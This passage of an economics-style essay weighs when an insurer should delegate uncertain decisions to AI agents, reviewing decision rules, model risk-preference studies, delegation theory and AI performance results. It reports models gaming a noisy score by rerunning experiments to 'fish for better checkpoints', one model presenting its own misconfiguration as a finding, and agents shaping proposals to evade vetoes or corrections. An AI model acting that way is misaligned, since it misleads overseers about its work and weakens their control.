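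An agent might well propose a better range than the insurer's engineers, because it has read more fire reports. But the choice of rule depends on how much the insurer minds losing money compared with missing a profit, which the agent can't learn by studying batteries and has to ask the managers. Once they have answered and approved the range and the options, the agent could quote for every battery at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Having an underwriter approve each quote, at level 4, would add little, because the managers would already have made the important decisions.

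None of the three rules covers an outcome that nobody has listed. The engineers' range covers only fires, so it would be the same if the battery also leaked something poisonous. Economists who study incomplete contracts have suggested assigning "unforeseen contingencies" a probability as a group and guessing what they would cost. Dominitz and Manski prefer to set limits on how good or bad the unlisted outcomes could be. They call the result a partially known unknown. An insurer can partly set such limits by contract. If the policy pays no more than $100,000 a year, whatever the cause, an unlisted harm can cost the insurer at most $94,000 per policy after the premium. The cap doesn't limit how many policies one defect could affect, or what a court might add.

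### How language models choose when the odds are unknown

An agent given no rule will still make a choice. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between a bet on an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and the same bet on an urn with 50 balls in an unstated mix. Most of the models, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, chose the urn with the known mix almost every time, far more often than people do. One Olmo 3 model chose according to the order in which the options appeared. When the researchers stated all the probabilities, a Qwen3 model that reasoned before answering almost always chose the option with the higher expected value.

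This suggests that wording alone could change a decision. The same agent might accept the battery business if the request gives a claim probability of 5.5%, and decline it if the request gives a range of 1% to 10%. But the urn test can't show how strongly the models avoid unknown odds, because its two bets offered equal prizes. A model with a slight preference for known odds would choose the known urn as reliably as one that follows maxmin. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to raise the prize on the unknown urn until the model switched.

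Older models also resembled people in some of these choices. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models six questions about preferences, including Ellsberg's, 100 times each. On five of the six questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly gave an answer that is typical of people and departs from expected utility. Claude 3 Opus did so on four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on three. These totals count responses to unknown odds together with other departures from expected utility, such as treating gains and losses differently. Telling a model to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers only modestly more rational.

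Two of the newer studies tested choices with known odds and also found that models have preferences of their own. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with stated average returns and stated variability. All twelve were risk averse, meaning they gave up some return for more safety, but how much they gave up varied with the company that made them. Moving an option to a different place in the list, or adding a clearly worse third option, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have a chosen risk attitude, and its choices closely matched the target. An insurer could presumably train a model in a similar way for unknown odds, once it had decided what attitude it wanted.

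*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on gambles with gains and losses, and told the reasoning models not to calculate expected values. Judging by their choices, GPT-5-Mini weighted a loss 4 times as heavily as an equal gain and Gemini-2.5-Flash 1.5 times as heavily, compared with 2.6 times for people. The researchers also measured what probability each model attached to words such as "likely" and "doubtful", which are common in engineers' reports. When they replaced the numerical odds with words to which the model had given similar probabilities, the models' choices became less consistent.

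Sometimes an agent has to infer the odds from past results. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models on gambles that either stated the odds or showed a history of outcomes. Models trained to reason chose similarly in both formats, while conversational models' choices differed greatly between them. This favours a reasoning model for an insurer with a year of battery claims to learn from.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measured how closely GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed expected utility when they sorted insurance claims and when they chose among 30 urn gambles, some of which hid part of the mix of balls. According to the study page *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed how closely GPT-4o followed expected utility in both tasks but had no such effect on Claude.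 Helzner did not design the study to test for ambiguity aversion, but it shows that a technical setting an insurer's managers may never see can affect how an agent decides.

Letting a model think for longer may not help. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, gave seven models questions with Knightian uncertainty, such as forecasts of one-off events and dilemmas with no settled answer, and varied how many reasoning steps they wrote. Across 7,875 responses, which included control questions, longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the Knightian questions by about 17 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 26). There was no such drop on the control questions, which had definite answers. The effect was clear in the mid-sized and larger open models, weaker in the two frontier models, and absent or reversed in the two smallest. The accuracy figures need some care because scoring answers to open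 dilemmas requires a judgement about what a good answer would be.

Most of the models in these studies are small or have newer successors, so an insurer would learn more from testing its own agent. The insurer could describe the battery policy several times without naming a decision rule, changing the order of the options and giving the odds as a range, as a midpoint or in words. If the agent's answer changes with the wording, the insurer can name a rule and check that the agent then accepts all, half or none of the business, as that rule requires.

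## What delegation theory says about uncertainty

Decision rules such as maxmin don't specify who should apply them. Economists study that question in delegation theory, which began with Bengt Holmström's work in the late 1970s. In Holmström's model, a principal has to set a number, such as a budget or a premium, without knowing which number is best. An agent knows the best number but prefers a somewhat higher one. The principal can choose alone or let the agent choose, perhaps within limits.

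In most models of this kind, the principal gains more from delegating when the right choice is more uncertain, because ignoring someone who knows the answer then leads to larger mistakes. This result is the reverse of the matching rule. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) calls this result the Uncertainty Principle and describes it as a standard prediction about when legislatures hand decisions to agencies.

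### Knowledge against bias

Suppose either an underwriter or an AI agent could set the premium for an insurance policy. The best premium differs between customers, and its variance, σ², measures how uncertain the insurer is before anyone studies the case. The loss from a wrong premium is the square of the error, so missing by $200 is four times as bad as missing by $100.

The underwriter's knowledge removes a share *h* of the variance. The remaining errors average out to zero, and the average loss is (1 − *h*)σ². The agent's knowledge removes a share *r*, but the agent also has a bias, which in delegation theory means a gap between what the agent aims at and what the principal wants. Here it aims *b* dollars too high, perhaps because its training rewarded revenue. If *x* is the agent's remaining error on a case, its loss is (*x* + *b*)² = *x*² + 2*bx* + *b*². The middle term averages zero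 because *x* does, so the average loss is (1 − *r*)σ² + *b*². The insurer does better with the agent whenever

(*r* − *h*)σ² > *b*².

If the agent knows more than the underwriter, the insurer should hand over the decision once uncertainty, σ, exceeds *b*/√(*r* − *h*). If the agent knows less, the left side is negative, so the insurer should keep the decision even if the agent has no bias, and more uncertainty makes handing over worse. Higher uncertainty therefore strengthens the case for giving the decision to whoever knows more, whether a person or a machine.

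The matching rule holds only if the agent's advantage (*r* − *h*) shrinks, or its bias grows, fast enough to outweigh the rise in σ². The table shows four possibilities for three policies, using invented figures. Each cell gives (*r* − *h*)σ², then *b*², then who should set the premium.

| | Ordinary car (σ = $100) | Old farmhouse (σ = $300) | New battery (σ = $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage stays at 0.2; bias stays at $60 | 2,000 < 3,600: underwriter | 18,000 > 3,600: agent | 200,000 > 3,600: agent |
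| Advantage falls from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1; bias stays at $60 | 4,000 > 3,600: agent | 18,000 > 3,600: agent | 100,000 > 3,600: agent |
| Advantage falls from 0.4 to 0.03 to 0.003; bias stays at $60 | 4,000 > 3,600: agent | 2,700 < 3,600: underwriter | 3,000 < 3,600: underwriter |
| Advantage stays at 0.4; bias grows from $60 to $200 to $700 | 4,000 > 3,600: agent | 36,000 < 40,000: underwriter | 400,000 < 490,000: underwriter |

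Only the last two rows fit the matching rule. In the second row, the agent's advantage is three quarters smaller for the battery than for the car, yet the insurer gains far more by letting the agent price the battery. With a bias of $60, the underwriter should price the battery only if the agent's advantage there is below 0.0036, about a third of one per cent of the variance.

The growing bias in the last row may be the more realistic reason for the rule to hold. An agent that favours high premiums has little room to overcharge for a car, because anyone can compare the quote with thousands of others, but the battery has no comparable quotes. If the insurer is unsure of the bias, *b*² becomes the average of the squared bias. An agent that is equally likely to aim $60 too high or $60 too low is therefore as bad for the insurer as one that always aims $60 too high, even though its bias averages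 zero.

The model treats overcharging and undercharging as equally bad, and can't account for a mistake that bankrupts the insurer. It applies only to decisions that lie on a number line, so it doesn't fit a choice between paying and refusing a disputed claim. It also omits the underwriter's wages, which would count in the agent's favour. To use the model, the insurer has to know *r*, *h* and *b*, and it probably doesn't know them for a new kind of problem.

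### Advice, limits and vetoes

The inequality compares only two arrangements, but the agent could also advise and let the underwriter decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal should delegate rather than ask for advice, unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

Advice from a biased agent loses information. Suppose the best premium for a battery is equally likely to be anywhere from $5,000 to $6,000, and the agent knows it exactly but wants to charge $100 more. If the underwriter believed the agent's figure, the agent would overstate the premium by $100, and if the underwriter subtracted $100 to correct for this, the agent would overstate it by $200. In the standard model of such advice, only vague statements are credible. Here the agent can report whether the best premium is below or above $5,300,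 and the underwriter then charges the midpoint of that range, either $5,150 or $5,650. An agent that knows the best premium is exactly $5,300 wants to charge $5,400, which is $250 away from both prices. If the best premium is below $5,300, the agent prefers the lower price, and if it is above, the higher one, so the agent has no reason to lie.

The table compares this with other arrangements. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

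| Arrangement | Average squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The underwriter charges everyone $5,500 | 83,333 | $289 |
| The agent advises and the underwriter decides | 30,833 | $176 |
| The agent decides | 10,000 | $100 |
| The agent decides, up to a limit of $5,900 | 8,667 | $93 |
| The agent learns only which $250 band the best premium is in, then advises | 5,208 | $72 |

Delegating can help even when the agent's advice would be useless. If the agent had a bias of $270, none of its reports would be credible, but letting it decide would still give a smaller typical error than the underwriter's $289.

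The limit of $5,900 is Holmström's solution for this case. The agent reaches the limit whenever the best premium is above $5,800, and the best premium then averages $5,900. If the best premium could be anywhere from $5,000 to $7,000, the limit would rise to $6,900, so the agent would get more freedom under greater uncertainty. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) give general conditions under which the principal does best to allow a single range of choices. These conditions hold when the two sides want similar enough things. Greater uncertainty does not always favor delegation, however. Anesi and Seidmann give an example with three possible states in which it makes delegation within limits less valuable.

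*Informational control and organizational design* shows that Dessein's ranking reverses when the principal can restrict how precise the expert's information is, as the last row of the table illustrates. An agent that knows only that the best premium is in the lowest band, from $5,000 to $5,250, expects it to be $5,125 and wants to charge $5,225. If the agent reports the band honestly, the underwriter charges $5,125. If it claims the next band up, the underwriter charges $5,375, which is further from the $5,225 the agent wants. The agent therefore tells the truth, and four honest bands are more useful to the underwriter than two vague statements. An insurer can restrict an AI agent's information fairly easily by choosing which files it may open.

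Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A veto resembles the approver level on Feng and colleagues' scale. If an agent predicts that the underwriter will veto the better option, it may propose one the underwriter will accept instead.

These results about advice assume that the agent adjusts its reports to how the principal will use them, which an AI agent may not do. If it always quotes $100 too much and doesn't react to being corrected, the underwriter can subtract $100 from every quote and get the best premium each time, which is better than any arrangement in the table. But if the developer keeps training the agent on what happens to its quotes, it may learn to raise them by another $100 to offset the correction.

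Subtracting a bias also requires knowing it. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) finds that when the expert's bias is uncertain, asking for advice can be better than delegating, contrary to Dessein's result. Uncertain bias may be the more relevant case for insurers, since few know the bias of their AI agents to the nearest $100.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal with formal authority can overrule the agent. But a principal who knows little about the choices will usually approve whatever the agent proposes, for fear of picking something worse, which gives the agent real authority.

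In their model, the principal learns what each possible project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent learns it with probability *e*. The principal's favourite project is worth *B* to the principal, and the agent's favourite is worth *αB* to the principal on average, where *α* measures how far their interests agree. Leaving aside the cost of finding out, the principal expects

- *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* with formal authority, by choosing when informed and otherwise approving the agent's proposal;
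- *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB* after handing formal authority to the agent, which chooses when informed and otherwise takes the principal's suggestion.

The difference is *Ee*(1 − *α*)*B*. Formal authority matters only when both sides are informed and they disagree.

Suppose the best terms for the battery are worth $100,000 to the insurer. The agent finds the terms it prefers 60% of the time, and those are worth $70,000 to the insurer. If the underwriter works out the best terms 20% of the time, the right to overrule the agent is worth $3,600. For a familiar product, where the underwriter works them out 90% of the time, that right is worth $16,200. The insurer should therefore be more willing to give up authority over the unfamiliar product.

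Aghion and Tirole add that an agent tries harder when nobody can overrule it. If delegating raised the agent's chance of finding its favourite terms from 60% to 70%, the insurer would expect $55,000 from delegating the battery decision and $53,600 from keeping it. For the familiar product, the figures would be $76,000 from delegating and $94,200 from keeping the decision. Aghion and Tirole therefore predict that principals will keep decisions about their "core competencies". They also predict that principals will delegate decisions about innovative changes more often than decisions about imitative ones, because a principal can learn a lot about an imitative change from organisations that have already tried it. They describe the evidence for this second prediction as weak.

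The argument about effort fits AI agents poorly. An insurer can order its agent to research every battery thoroughly, and the agent will keep doing so even if an underwriter overruled it last week. Without the extra effort, the insurer's only reason to delegate in the model is to save the underwriter's time. That may be reason enough if the right to overrule is worth only $3,600.

The distinction between formal and real authority applies better to AI agents. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority. An underwriter who must approve 200 unfamiliar quotes before lunch has formal authority over all of them but real authority over very few. The agent is then formally at level 4 but close to level 5 in practice. This happens most easily with uncertain problems, where the matching rule relies most on human approval.

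### Accuracy, alignment and reach

Most economic models of delegation assume that the principal knows the agent's bias. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and applies the theory to AI. It considers three features of an agent: accuracy (how good its beliefs are), alignment (how closely its values match the principal's) and reach (the range of actions and problems open to it).

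They first ask when a principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision. A theorem that Kevin Dorst and colleagues published in 2021 shows that, if the agent shares the principal's values, the principal should be willing only when it totally trusts the agent. Total trust means that for any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*, a principal who learns that the agent expects *X* to be at least *t* also expects *X* to be at least *t*. For example, if the insurer learns that the agent expects battery policies to earn at least $500 each, the insurer must expect the same. This must also hold for hailstorms, lawsuits and everything else, so an agent that is excellent at judging fires but too optimistic about lawsuits fails the test.

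When values may differ as well, Herrmann and colleagues prove that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment. Suppose that even after learning exactly what the agent believes and values, the insurer would prefer option A in some situation where the agent prefers option B. Then there is a possible decision in which the choice between A and B matters only in that situation. The agent would pick B, and the insurer would be worse off. A principal should therefore be willing to delegate every possible decision only if it has no such disagreement with the agent. The proof assumes that any such decision might arise, which is a strong assumption about the decisions an insurer faces in practice.

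A principal who delegates only one kind of decision can tolerate more disagreement with the agent. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a bet on rain. A ticket pays $1 if it rains, and the principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent is underconfident because it puts the chance of rain at 60% when rain is certain and at 40% when rain is impossible. If the ticket costs 50 cents, the agent buys it only when it will rain and makes 25 cents on average, while the principal alone would break even. At any other price, delegating is at least as good as choosing alone. The principal can therefore safely delegate this kind of decision, even though the two still disagree. A principal who heard the agent's 60% estimate would pay 90 cents for the ticket, while the agent would refuse it at that price.

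They also give an example in which bias outweighs accuracy. A box holds −5, 3 or 8 dollars with equal probability, and the principal can open it and take the result or leave it shut and get nothing. Always opening it earns (−5 + 3 + 8)/3 = 2 dollars on average. Before choosing, the agent looks into a different box, which rules out one of the three amounts. But the agent's preferences differ from the principal's, so it acts as if opening the box were worth either 4 dollars more than it is or 3 dollars less. Each bias is equally likely, and the principal doesn't know which one the agent has.

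| Value ruled out | The box may hold | Average if opened | Agent with no bias | Agent with bias +4 | Agent with bias −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 or 8 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| 3 | −5 or 8 | 1.5 | Opens | Opens | Leaves it shut |
| 8 | −5 or 3 | −1 | Leaves it shut | Opens | Leaves it shut |
| **Principal's average earnings** | | | **2.33** | **2.00** | **1.83** |

An agent with no bias would be worth using, because its information adds 0.33. An agent that overvalues opening the box always opens it, which wastes its information, and one that undervalues opening it opens it too rarely. Since each bias is equally likely, the principal can expect 23/12, or about 1.92, from delegating, and would do better by 0.08 to keep the decision. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but their printed score makes the agent look much worse than this, because it counts missed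 winnings as losses and omits two gains, of 3 and 8, listed in their table of states.

The narrow margin makes the effect of more uncertainty easy to see. If every payoff is three times as large, so that the box holds −15, 9 or 24, always opening earns 6.00. The agent that overvalues opening by 4 still always opens, so it earns the same. But an undervaluation of 3 is now too small to change any decision, so the agent with that bias earns the full 7.00. Delegating is therefore worth 6.50 on average, more than always opening, and the principal should hand over the box. Only the spread of the payoffs and their average have changed, while the bias and the quality of the agent's information are the same.

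In a further example, the principal and the agent have identical beliefs and values but access to different boxes. Both open a box only when its average is not negative. The principal has access to three boxes and earns 0.67 per box on average. The agent has access to the same three and two better ones, and earns 1.90 per box. The principal would gain from delegating even if the agent kept a fee of 1.00 per box. Wider access can also do harm. An agent that negotiates with thousands of battery makers at once may find the insurer better business, but it may instead attract every maker with something to hide. The matching rule classifies the problem the principal has now, but delegating that problem may change which problems come up.

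An insurer could estimate some of these quantities by experiment. Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating "delegate" and "decide alone" like two slot machines, trying both and gradually favouring whichever works better. They caution that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. It also needs many similar decisions with quick results, which the insurer has for windscreens but not for new batteries.

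### Delegating without probabilities

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides hold probabilities and maximise expected utility, but acknowledge that this is rarely true in practice. Under Knightian uncertainty, the insurer has no σ² to put into the inequality. Several papers from 2026 deal with this case.

In *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), the principal knows the agent's bias and the range that contains the best decision, but not how likely each value in the range is. The principal judges each arrangement by its largest possible regret, which here is the worst-case squared error. Suppose again that the best premium lies between $5,000 and $6,000. *Delegation without Priors* proves that, if the insurer must choose one fixed set of permitted premiums, it should let the agent charge anything in the range as long as the bias is at most half the range's width,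 or $500. If the bias is larger, the insurer should fix the premium at $5,500.

When every premium in the range was equally likely, giving the agent full freedom beat a fixed premium only up to a bias of about $289. Without those probabilities, the insurer is more willing to delegate, because it compares the agent's bias with the largest error a fixed premium could cause rather than the typical error. Carrasco and Moreira went further in a 2013 result, which McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) discuss in *Prior-Free Delegation*. If there is no limit on how high or low the best decision could be, the principal should give the agent complete freedom, since any restriction might keep the agent arbitrarily far from the right choice.

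He and colleagues also show that the insurer can do better by choosing the limits partly at random. Under the best such rule, the agent may always charge a standard premium, may never charge slightly more, and may sometimes choose from a higher range whose ends vary randomly. With a bias of $500, the standard premium is $5,408, the forbidden gap runs up to at least $5,592, and the worst-case loss falls by a third. The rule is still best if the insurer knows only that the bias is at most $500. But with a bias of $100, randomising reduces the worst-case loss by only about 0.01%, so an insurer with a mildly biased agent can ignore randomising.

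Uncertainty about an agent's aims can justify either giving it more discretion or limiting trust in its advice. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, find that it can justify more discretion, including choices that would never be best for the principal. According to McGovern and colleagues, the principal in that model still knows what the agent would most like to do in each state. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, consider an adviser that is honest with a known probability and might otherwise report anything. The decision-maker should then accept advice at face value only within a "trust region" of beliefs, and treat more extreme advice as if it lay on the region's edge. For instance, an underwriter might accept any claim rate the agent reports between 2% and 8%, but act on 2% if the agent reports 0.1%. If the probability of honesty is below some threshold, the advice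 is useless.

In the models of He and McGovern, the agent knows the best decision exactly, so only the principal is uncertain. With the new battery, the agent may know no more than anyone else. Suppose the underwriter can narrow the right premium to a range *v* dollars wide and charges the middle, which is wrong by at most *v*/2. The agent can narrow it to a range *w* dollars wide but charges *b* dollars above the middle, so it could be wrong by as much as *w*/2 + *b*. If the insurer wants to minimize the largest possible error, it should let the agent decide when *v* − *w* > 2*b*.

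With a bias of $100, the agent's range has to be more than $200 narrower than the underwriter's for its worst error to be smaller. An agent that has read thousands of fire reports might manage that. If the battery is so new that neither can narrow the range, the agent's worst error is $600 and the underwriter's is $500. The matching rule is then right unless the underwriter's time costs more than the $100 reduction in worst error is worth.

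## Whether AI gets worse as problems become less rule-bound

In the models of delegation, the insurer's choice depends on how much the agent knows compared with the underwriter, but the models don't predict how that comparison changes from one kind of problem to another. The matching rule does, because its first premise is that AI agents make worse decisions as problems become less rule-bound. Agents do worse on rule-bound problems than this premise would lead us to expect, since even the best AI models often fail to follow a long written policy. Their results on the least rule-bound problems are very uneven.

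### Mathematics

Rules can determine whether an answer is right without specifying how to find it. For example, the rules of logic determine whether a mathematical proof is valid, but they don't specify which of countless possible steps to try. The rules for the windscreen schedule determine both whether an answer is right and how to find it.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, remained unproved for 167 years. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with the company's model, Claude, and released it in November 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

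This is hard to reconcile with Duke Corporate Education's claim that only people can invent options without precedent. Alpöge guided the approach to the proof, but also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The quote doesn't settle who had the decisive idea, since the last stage of a proof can be mostly technical. Duke Corporate Education could reply that mathematics is a complicated domain, where it already accepts that AI innovates. That would preserve its classification but concede that AI can contribute to work nobody has done before, which is most of what a manager would want to know.

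To measure how often AI succeeds, researchers need a fixed set of problems rather than one famous proof. Mathematicians wrote one such set, FrontierMath, with answers that a computer can check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

Repeated attempts can turn a low success rate into a high one when answers are easy to check. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including a correct proof, which a proof checker will identify. Without a checker, someone choosing among the 300 at random would be right only 1% of the time. No program could identify the right reading of "sudden escape of water" among 300 written by an agent.

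Developers can also use automatic checks to train models by rewarding correct answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to this kind of training, but says it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

Even in mathematics, where a computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, people still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) describes an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checkable Lean version while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased.

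### Forecasts

Forecasters cannot check an answer before giving it, so forecasting tests whether AI depends on immediate checks. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI systems with professional forecasters on the same questions. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but was 20 points a year before that.

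Metaculus scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A lead of 20 points means that when the bots gave the outcome a 50% chance, the professionals typically gave it about 61%. A lead of 0.26 points is the difference between 50% and 50.1%.

If every one-off event counts as uncertain, this result contradicts the first premise. But many one-off events have base rates, or records of how often similar things have happened. Someone forecasting whether a central bank will raise interest rates next month can look up hundreds of earlier meetings. A ceasefire between two countries is harder to forecast because people may disagree about which earlier wars were similar, but they can still count past cases. Forecasters asked whether a new type of home battery will be common in 2046 have far fewer past cases to draw on.

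Forecasting contests contain few questions of that last kind, because the organisers need answers within months. They also have to define in advance what will count as a yes, which excludes the hardest part of Knightian uncertainty, the outcome that nobody has listed. Metaculus could ask whether the new battery will cause a fire by August, but not whether it will do something nobody has thought of.

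A good record on varied questions provides some evidence about unfamiliar ones. If events that a bot gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, the record works as a base rate for the bot's judgement, even though the events have little in common. The insurer could reasonably give some weight to such a bot's estimate of battery fires next year. It would have less reason to trust the bot's estimate for the next twenty years, because none of the questions in the record ran that long.

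Hurricanes are uncertain in a different way, because small differences in the atmosphere today can shift a storm's path by hundreds of miles by the end of the week. Yet Google DeepMind's weather model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) compares the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as accurately.

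Here the uncertainty is large, but the physics doesn't change. Forecasters have decades of storms to learn from and find out within days whether each forecast was right. The insurer has no such history for its battery. A new battery could be harder for an AI system to forecast than the atmosphere, even if it is much simpler.

Experiments with simple games also suggest that AI copes well with uncertainty it can learn about. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models, all now several generations old, against 360 people, 120 in each of three games. In one game, players repeatedly drew from four decks of cards without knowing what the decks paid. Two decks gave bigger immediate rewards but did worse in the long run. All five models beat the people, and most also learned faster which decks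 to avoid.

In the second game, players knew the odds. A coin lay in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and players bet on the colour of its box. The models almost always chose the more common colour, while people often failed to when the split was six to four. People bet more as the odds improved, but the models adjusted their bets much less. Two of them, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, staked around 90% whatever the odds. An insurer using an agent that behaved this way would get good estimates of which risks were worth taking but poor guidance on how much to put on each.

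### Open-ended work

Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could do its own staff's work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to human work, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

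The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. For example, in a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the tested models so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart. However, Epoch had dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

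*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the November follow-up, tested newer models and found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that asking a model to check its own work would not have fixed the problem. However, two Claude models matched an outside contractor at analysing a data centre.

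These results support the first premise better than those from mathematics or forecasting. The tasks have no fixed procedure and often no single right answer. But they also take many steps and rely on human graders, so the low scores could have several causes.

Another Epoch experiment helps to separate them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the human method and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of processor time to think of ideas, test them and improve them. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. At equal training time, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

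The need to come up with a new idea explains only part of this failure, because models that knew the idea still struggled to make it work. Owen and Bye also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the human paper in training and remembered details of it. Astra did best by partly rebuilding the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original result.

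The task's numerical score made it checkable in a sense, but every check took a training run, and scores varied by chance from run to run. Both models exploited this by repeating nearly identical runs and keeping good results, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If chance alone gives a method's scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically score about 1.5 points above the method's average, so even a method that does nothing will seem to help. Repeated attempts don't create this problem with a proof checker, because an invalid proof fails every time it is submitted.

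According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the Remote Labor Index from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs contains 240 real freelance projects, in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis, for which clients paid a combined $144,000. Human judges compare each agent's work with a professional's. When the index came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Clients' briefs usually make these projects fairly clear, and the designs are seldom unprecedented, so neither ambiguity nor novelty seems enough to explain why Fable 5 fell short on the other 84%.

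### Messy tasks and sudden shocks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tried in 2025 to measure what makes real work harder than test questions. It had timed skilled people on many tasks, mostly in software, and calculated each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completed with a 50% success rate. The time horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, in later tests, around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to emptysqua.re's *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

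METR also scored tasks for "messiness" using 16 factors, such as whether mistakes were irreversible, whether each attempt used up a limited resource, and whether success was hard to recognize. Messiness lowered the models' performance more than people's. But METR found that models were improving at about the same rate on messier and tidier tasks, so the gap was no evidence of a fixed limit.

The three factors just mentioned each make it harder to try something, see what happens and try again, which is different from uncertainty in the economists' sense. The solution to a tidy task can still be unknown. A task can also be messy while following a rule exactly, as paying a windscreen claim is, to a small degree, by METR's definition if the insurer can't get the money back.

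METR's update in November 2026 added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the staff's view of the designs, but the change over the year suggests that models are improving at this work too.

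Companies that build AI find a similar gap in their own work. OpenAI reported that its models did less well on tasks from its employees than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates derived from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The size of those ratios depends on how benchmark scores are converted into hours, but a principal who relied on the benchmark alone would clearly expect too much.

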